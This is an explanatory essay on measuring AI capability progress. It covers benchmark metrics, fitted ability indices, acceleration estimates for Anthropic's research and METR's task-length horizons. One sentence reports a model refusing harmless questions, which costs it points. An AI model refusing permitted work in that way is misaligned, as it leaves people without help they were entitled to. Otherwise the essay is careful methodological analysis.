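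The bottom end of the scale has the same weakness. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open mathematical problems and a budget of $300 for each. One system scored 3%, which is two problems, and the others scored 0%. A ratio or log-odds gain can't be calculated from a score of zero. A system with a true success rate of 4% would solve none of the 68 about 6% of the time, so the test can't separate the leader from the rest. The two solutions are still important as mathematics, since one solution is enough to settle an open problem.

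### Scoring the FrontierMath miss

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on it by the end of 2026. By September 2026 models had reached 94%. The forecast was too low by 62 percentage points, or by a factor of 33 in the odds (15.7 ÷ 0.47).

Points are a poor measure of how far off this forecast was because the largest possible miss from 32% is 68 points. If models had reached 99% instead of 94%, the miss would have grown by only 5 points, but the ratio of actual to forecast odds would have grown from 33 to 210. Odds also make this miss look larger relative to others. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. That miss is about half as large as the first in points (30 versus 62), but only 38%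 as large in log-odds.

Time is a third possible unit. Todd had expected 97% in 2030 and describes the 94% as more than three years early. Time is probably the most useful unit for planning.

Errors in the test may explain part of the miss. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version the following month that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Todd was forecasting scores on the old version, where so many errors would have made 94% almost impossible.

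| Assumption about the faulty problems | Forecast, on sound problems | Score | Miss in points | Miss in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They made no difference | 32% | 94% | 62 | 33 times |
| No model could score on them | 55% (32 ÷ 0.58) | 94% | 39 | 13 times |

The second row is an extreme case, because some faults were harmless. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that several models had correctly answered one public problem as printed, even though its statement contained a misprint. The forecast was much too low either way. The same adjustment applies to a more accurate forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, when the actual score was 40.7%. On sound problems alone, the models may already have scored as high as 70%, which would make the later rise to 94% less abrupt than it looks.

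The way a tester runs a model can change its score as much as a year of progress does. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported over 32% for its o3-mini model with a programming tool, while Epoch's own setup got 11% from the same model. The gap is about 21 points, or a factor of about 3.8 in odds. A forecast question about a benchmark should therefore name the version, the tester and the tools allowed.

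### Succeeding once or every time

Most published scores are the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models succeed consistently. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would get every variant in a family right four times in a row, or 16 correct attempts in total.

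The five most consistent models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if all 16 tries were right. The table shows how much scores for the same answers can differ depending on how they are summarized.

| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
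| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

If attempts were independent, a model that scores 97.8% on a single try would get all 16 attempts at a question right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because its failures cluster on a few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. An analyst therefore has to measure consistency directly rather than calculate it from the single-try score.

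GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when a model must succeed on all 16 tries. Opus fails 4.0 times as often as Astra on the first measure and 4.9 times as often on the second, so the ratio of failures hardly changes. The single-try scores already contained most of this information, but it is hard to see when the gap is stated in points. Opus's refusals to answer harmless questions also account for 4.4 of the 29.4 points.

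"At least one of 16" is relevant if someone can easily recognize a correct answer, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. "All 16" is closer to what matters when a system runs unattended, and it can also show gains that "at least one of 16" doesn't. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its chance of at least one success stayed near 100%, but its chance of 16 successes rose from 63.1% to 80.5%.

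The 86% does not measure how consistently models succeed in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. It also has no human comparison, because nobody measured how often a person would get 16 in a row. On a single try, people answered 90.8% of the 136 original questions correctly, which is below the top models' scores on the full set.

Repeating the same questions also narrows the margin of error less than asking new ones would. Six attempts at 544 questions give 3,264 answers. If these were all independent, the margin of error for GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 97.8% would be ±0.5 points, but the published margin, which accounts for the families, is ±1.5 points.

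### Metrics that produce sudden jumps

A metric that requires many things to go right at once can also make steady progress look abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Such jumps worried people concerned with safety because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

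*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has 16 steps, a model has the same, independent chance of getting each step right, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03% |
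| 80% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 85% |

The ability in the left column can improve steadily while the score on the right stays near zero and then climbs steeply. On a test with 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score 0%. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic by OpenAI's GPT-3 models on how many symbols were wrong, instead of on exact matches, the jumps became smooth improvement. With larger test sets, they also found that the smaller models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which give no credit for an answer that is almost right.

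Wei replied that exact answers are often what people want, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless. That is a fair defense of the metric, but it doesn't show that the jump was unpredictable. Du and colleagues (2024) raised a stronger objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by how well they predict text and found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level, even under metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and several co-authors later added that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast from a model's size because they depend on the probability the model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one.

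The 2023 argument shows that a jump on an all-or-nothing test is weak evidence of a jump in ability, but it doesn't rule out real jumps in ability. For safety testing, it makes sense to record partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, alongside the final success rate. A rise in the per-step success rate from 60% to 80% would then give a warning well before perfect answers become common.

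### Averaging across benchmarks

Companies often summarize a model by its average score on several benchmarks. The choice of average can decide which model wins.

| | Test A | Test B | Mean of scores | Mean of log-odds, converted back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 74% |
| Model Y | 90% | 40% | 65% | 71% |

Model Y has the higher plain mean because it leads by 10 points on test B and trails by only 5 on test A. Model X has the higher mean log-odds because it makes half as many errors as Y on test A. If the two tests represent equal parts of someone's workload, the plain mean is the right one to use, since it gives the share of tasks the model will complete successfully. The mean of log-odds makes more sense as a summary of ability.

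Computer engineers had a similar dispute in the 1980s over how to average running times. They usually divided each machine's time by that of a reference machine, a step called normalizing. Suppose machine P runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and machine Q runs them in 10 and 100. With P as the reference, Q's normalized times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so Q looks five times slower. With Q as the reference, P has the same average, so P looks five times slower. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, recommended the geometric mean, which gives the same comparison whichever machine is the reference. In this example it is √(10 × 0.1) = 1, so the machines tie.

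James E. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that a good summary should track the total time. P needs 1,001 seconds for both programs and Q needs 110, so a user who runs each program equally often should buy Q. The geometric mean is consistent, but here it doesn't measure the total time, which is what matters to the user.

A geometric mean of success-rate ratios doesn't depend on which model is the reference, but it does depend on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. Dividing Model Y's scores by Model X's gives 0.95 and 1.33, with a geometric mean of 1.12, so Y looks 12% better. Dividing Y's error rates by X's gives 2 and 0.86, with a geometric mean of 1.31, so Y looks 31% worse. Averaging log-odds gives the same comparison whichever model is the reference and whichever outcome is counted, and puts Y's odds of success at 0.86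 times X's.

Averaging log-odds, however, gives too much influence to benchmarks that are nearly solved. On a test with 500 questions, missing one instead of two doubles the odds, so that single question counts as much in the average as a rise from 50% to 67% on another test of any size. Scores of 0% or 100% cause the same trouble as forecasts of 0%. Before averaging log-odds, an analyst should therefore drop tests on which the AI systems score close to the floor or the ceiling, and adjust the rest for guessing and known faults. A statistical model that estimates scores from many benchmarks can deal with these problems more systematically, because it can give less weight to tests that no longer separate one AI system from another.

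## Scores on a fitted ability scale

A statistical model can put AI models that never took the same test on one scale, because it estimates the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each AI model. Psychologists developed these "item-response" models for exams, and AI researchers now use them to measure the pace of progress. Calling a score "10% higher" on such a scale is meaningless, and the claim that "progress has doubled" rests on an assumption that researchers can only partly check against the test data.

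### One line for models and tests

The usual version adds a slope to the logistic formula for success on a task:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty succeeds half the time. On a test with a steep slope, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most tasks to passing most of them. Benchmarks that mix easy and hard tasks have gentler slopes.

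Suppose three models take two tests, and both tests have a slope of 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not taken |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not taken | 73% |

In log-odds, A scores 1 and B scores 2 on the easy test, while B scores −1 and C scores 1 on the hard test. If the easy test has difficulty 0, A's ability is 1 and B's is 2. B's ability is 1 below the hard test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. C's ability is 1 above it, so C's ability is 4. The formula then predicts that A would score 12% on the hard test and C would score 98% on the easy one.

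C leads A by 3 units only if the two tests have the same slope. If the hard test has a slope of 2, the same four scores give it a difficulty of 2.5 and C an ability of 3, so C leads by 2 units. The scores in the table don't determine the slope, because only B took both tests. Scores from a second model on both tests would determine it, as long as the logistic formula is correct.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, work the same way, with an opponent in place of the test:

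chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 100 points gives 64%. One unit of natural log-odds is about 174 points. Some chatbot leaderboards calculate Elo ratings from votes in which people see two models' answers and pick the better one. A 400-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model's answers ten times out of eleven, not that its answers are ten times as good.

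Elo's formula also implies that if A beats B at odds of 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, A should beat C at 100 to 1. Anyone with enough contest results can check this. If A beats C at only 20 to 1, the two 400-point steps don't add up to 800, and the scale is misleading over that range.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the item-response formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It used each model's average score on a whole benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. A computer then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

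Many sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes fit the data equally well. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a language test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

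| Model | Scale in the 2025 paper | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 2.16 | 136.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.65 | 150 |

GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the first scale and 19% higher on the second. Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, because both scales have an arbitrary zero point. For the same reason, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

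Comparing gaps between scores is safer than comparing the scores themselves. Ho and colleagues suggest using the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, and put o1-mini about half a jump above GPT-4. The gap is 53% of that jump on the paper's scale and 44% on ECI. Changing only a scale's zero and unit would not affect this percentage, but the two scales come from separate fits to different data. A ratio of gaps can therefore shift by several percentage points when Epoch AI updates the index.

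Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, from both internal and public benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. Both indices assume that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found that this works well on most benchmarks. However, Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The choice of benchmarks therefore favors some companies. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight without adding any questions.

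### Are the points equal steps?

The claim "progress doubled" compares two rates of gain, so changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't affect whether it is true. But the claim requires a point gained in 2026 to represent as much ability as a point gained in 2023. In Stevens's terms, the index must be an interval scale. Measurement theorists have argued for decades about whether fitting an item-response model can show that it is.

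Supporters of the simplest item-response model, developed by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, argue that its scores form an interval scale when the model fits. They rely on a theorem that the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. Suppose every pairing of a person with a test question is ranked by the chance of success. If the ranking meets certain consistency conditions, there are scores for ability and difficulty whose differences reproduce it, and only their zero and unit are arbitrary. One condition is that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Rasch's model meets this condition because it gives every question the same slope.

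Critics such as the psychologist Joel Michell reply that whether an ability has equal steps is an empirical question, and that fitting a model that assumes equal steps doesn't test for them. Test data are also noisy, so a good fit is weak evidence that the exact conditions hold.

A further objection is that even a perfect fit doesn't determine whether ability gains are constant or growing. If we replace each ability and difficulty with its exponential, and call the results A and D, the chance of success becomes A ÷ (A + D) when all slopes are 1. The predictions are exactly the same, but equal differences on the original scale become equal ratios on the new one. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year. On the exponential scale, the best models' ability would multiply by 1.73 every year, so each year's gain would be 73% larger than the last.

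The best argument for the original scale is that each additional unit multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that each unit takes the same effort to gain or has the same consequences.

There is less reason to treat steps on the ECI scale as equal than steps in Rasch's model, because ECI's benchmarks have different slopes. Suppose one benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and another has difficulty 0.5 and slope 3. A model with ability −1 scores 27% on the first and 1% on the second, while a model with ability 2 scores 88% and 99%. The second benchmark is harder than the first for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one, which breaks the condition that benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for every model. The spacing of ECI scores therefore depends on the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues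 chose mainly for simplicity.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI used the index to test whether progress had sped up. It kept the 17 models that had set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a change of pace, fitting two straight lines that met at each date. The errors were smallest for April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

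The 90% interval for that ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the date could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so the analysis can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same speed-up, 1.95 times from April 2024, but with much of the same data. When they tested their method on simulated data in which progress was perfectly steady, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence.

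Some of that evidence came from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on ECI, an index of mathematics tests and METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time). On these three measures, the best fit was one line for ordinary models and a higher, steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. Those tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. There were also few early results, so a change in trend would have been hard to detect.

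The measures have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement more convincing. Like fitted ability scores, time horizons don't provide equal steps. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A different spacing of the scores could remove the acceleration on ECI. The record was about 127 in April 2024. If each point above 127 represented only 54% as much ability as a point below it, progress would have been equally fast before and after that date. A benchmark that only separates models above 127 would fit just as well as before, with a slope 1.85 times as steep, just as the hard test in the three-model example fitted with either slope. Only benchmarks that separate models on both sides of 127 can show which spacing is right, and only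 if the logistic curve describes them. Epoch AI's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 doesn't include this uncertainty, because it comes from resampling the models while keeping the same formula.

### Anthropic's index after October 2025

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has grown on average 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR concludes more broadly that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

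Others have fitted lines to similar data. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's graph under different assumptions. Anthropic had already published its own estimates in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend.

| Who fitted the lines | Assumption | Growth after ÷ growth before |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
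| METR | Other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR | Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay | One-off jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Break at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Break at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |

Anthropic's two figures differ so much because very few models came after the later break, and the high score for Mythos Preview dominated the fit. A jump followed by a return to the old pace would also have very different implications from a lasting increase in pace. A company can get a jump by training a larger model once, but it can't do that every few months without much more computing power.

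In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that public models alone could support a single jump, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. He also notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 with the new data. dprkay's version, which allows both a jump and a steeper slope, also fits well, so a speed-up of about 1.6 times is a reasonable alternative to METR's figure.

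METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth and make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

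METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that METR guesses AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

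The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR with a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that began in 2024. The industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, because Anthropic's models showed no break that year. Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and was about the same size, so each company has doubled its pace once, and no company is moving four times as fast as before. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later from the same large-scale training in reasoning, which would explain a doubling without any help from AI researchers.

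More recent scores are some evidence that the industry as a whole has improved faster than it did in 2024, when Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models. At that pace, the record would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by early November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is almost half a year ahead of the trend, but one model isn't enough to establish a new rate.

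The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

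METR was right about the wording, because reasonable analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. A company that sets a threshold at "twice as fast" should specify the index, the baseline period and the models to include before it has the results. It should also decide whether the best estimate must reach 2 or the interval need only include 2.

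### What to report with an index score

A score needs its anchors and the date of the index. Readers learn little from "Claude Fable 5 scores 162 on ECI" alone. If the report adds that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, they can see that Claude Fable 5 is about 60% as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A score also needs an interval. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159 to 166. At 14 points a year, that range spans half a year of progress, so a lead of one or two points over a rival may not be real.

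The index can't replace success rates on named tasks, which make the gain concrete. The 12.5 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 are about half a unit on the 2025 paper's scale. On a benchmark where GPT-5 scores 50%, this gap predicts a score of 63% for Claude Fable 5 if the slope is as gentle as WinoGrande's, and 89% if it is four times as steep.

To test a claim about acceleration, the analyst should also repeat the calculation on another scale that keeps the models in the same order, for example one that shrinks the steps above the middle of the range. The report can then state how much shrinking would make the acceleration disappear. For METR's main estimate, those steps would have to shrink by a little under half.

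Some findings depend only on the order of the models, so they hold on every such scale. One example is each new Claude model's lag, the time since a rival company first released a model that scored at least as high. In Epoch AI's table, the lag was 2.3 months for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 5.5 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. It was between 1.8 and 3.6 months for the four Opus models released from November 2025 to May 2026. Claude Fable 5 had no lag in June, although its lead over a seven-week-old OpenAI model was well within the margin of error. Anthropic fell behind its rivals during 2025 and then caught up, which fits nostalgebraist's account. But lags can't show whether the whole industry sped up, because they would stay the same or shrink if every company accelerated together.

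## Task length as a unit of capability

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in terms of the time a person needs to do a task, instead of the arbitrary points of a fitted ability scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the unit and put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. This means the model succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 50 minutes. Horizons, unlike ECI scores, can be compared as ratios. But a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable, and a horizon is much less precise than a figure like "2 hours 17 minutes" suggests.

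### From test results to a horizon

Until November 2026 METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on expert judgment.
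2. The AI model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A computer fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve is the item-response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. It has two parameters for each model, a horizon and a slope:

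odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^slope.

When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds are 1, or 50%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so

80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 4^(1 ÷ slope).

METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two figures imply a slope of 0.815, which determines the rest of the curve.

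| Success rate | Odds of success | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 29 seconds |

The 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a headline that omits the success rate could be wrong by a factor of five. The last row is only what the formula implies. In a note for METR on the method's limitations (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of those tasks were broken, no model could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

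### Why the 80% horizon is shaky

The gap between the two horizons was even wider for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 10. Compared with GPT-5, the first figure is 5.2 times as long and the second only 2.8 times as long. (METR had enlarged the task set and corrected an error in the fitting between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough.)

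Part of this gap comes from the shape of the curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Those failures force the fitted curve to be flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

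Barry tried about a dozen other curves. The one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope. For Opus 4.6, it implies a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes. With a common slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, so both must grow at the same rate. Apparent differences between the growth of 50% and 80% horizons may therefore reflect the fit more than reliability. Moss (2026) goes much further, arguing in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

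### A measure of difficulty, not of working time

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can work. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But an agent that ran unattended all night may have spent the time on something a person could do in an hour.

The horizon also doesn't mark a length below which tasks are safe to delegate. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially if errors are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human labor either. Even if people step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

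The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task had the same result every time. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian calculated that this figure would be about 60% if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had a 50% chance of success.

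Finally, the person in the definition is new to the task. METR's testers average about five years of relevant experience, but they see each task for the first time, like a contractor or a new hire. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so the same job would count as a shorter task.

### Are equal multiples equal steps?

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 to 30 minutes looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The fitted curve also assumes that each doubling of task length cuts a model's odds of success by a fixed percentage (43% for GPT-5).

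Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, and allowed the relationship between difficulty and human time to curve. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take a few minutes. This is why going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

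Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's type of curve did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AI models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models the curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch has little effect on current horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth of horizons, but they see no reason why tasks longer than a day should follow the straight line, and another flat or steep stretch could appear there.

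Their most surprising result came from taking each model's estimated ability from their own analysis, which doesn't depend on the straight line, and rescaling it to fit METR's chart. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than their own corrected horizons did. Equal distances on METR's chart are therefore roughly equal steps in ability, at least by the log-odds convention of fitted scales. But the chart's task-length labels are inaccurate between 2 and 30 minutes, and correcting them would make the steps unequal.

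### Errors in the human times

The human times are uncertain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Many of the longest times are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry considers this figure very uncertain.

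Correcting for failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR's average excludes that attempt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections are similar in size, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

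ErnestScribbler also asked what would happen if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one tester typically differs from another. Horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, so the trend line moves up without becoming steeper. With a doubling time of four months, the error changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

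This protection fails if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler gives the example of stronger testers getting the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it is. The data needed to test this aren't public. Most of the longer tasks also have only estimated times, and Kwa reports a colleague's worry (Tom Cunningham's) that a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025.

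METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Without the public tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

### The top of the range

By early 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. No task was longer than 30 hours, and only 19 were longer than 8. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least some of the time (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Because so few tasks were still too hard for the model, the data barely constrain the upper part of its curve. The 95% interval for its 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview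 in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. The earlier plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, compared with about seven months in the original paper, which covered 2019 to early 2025.

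Models did worse on the new open-ended tasks. In one, they designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Reporting a single time horizon for both kinds of work would hide this difference.

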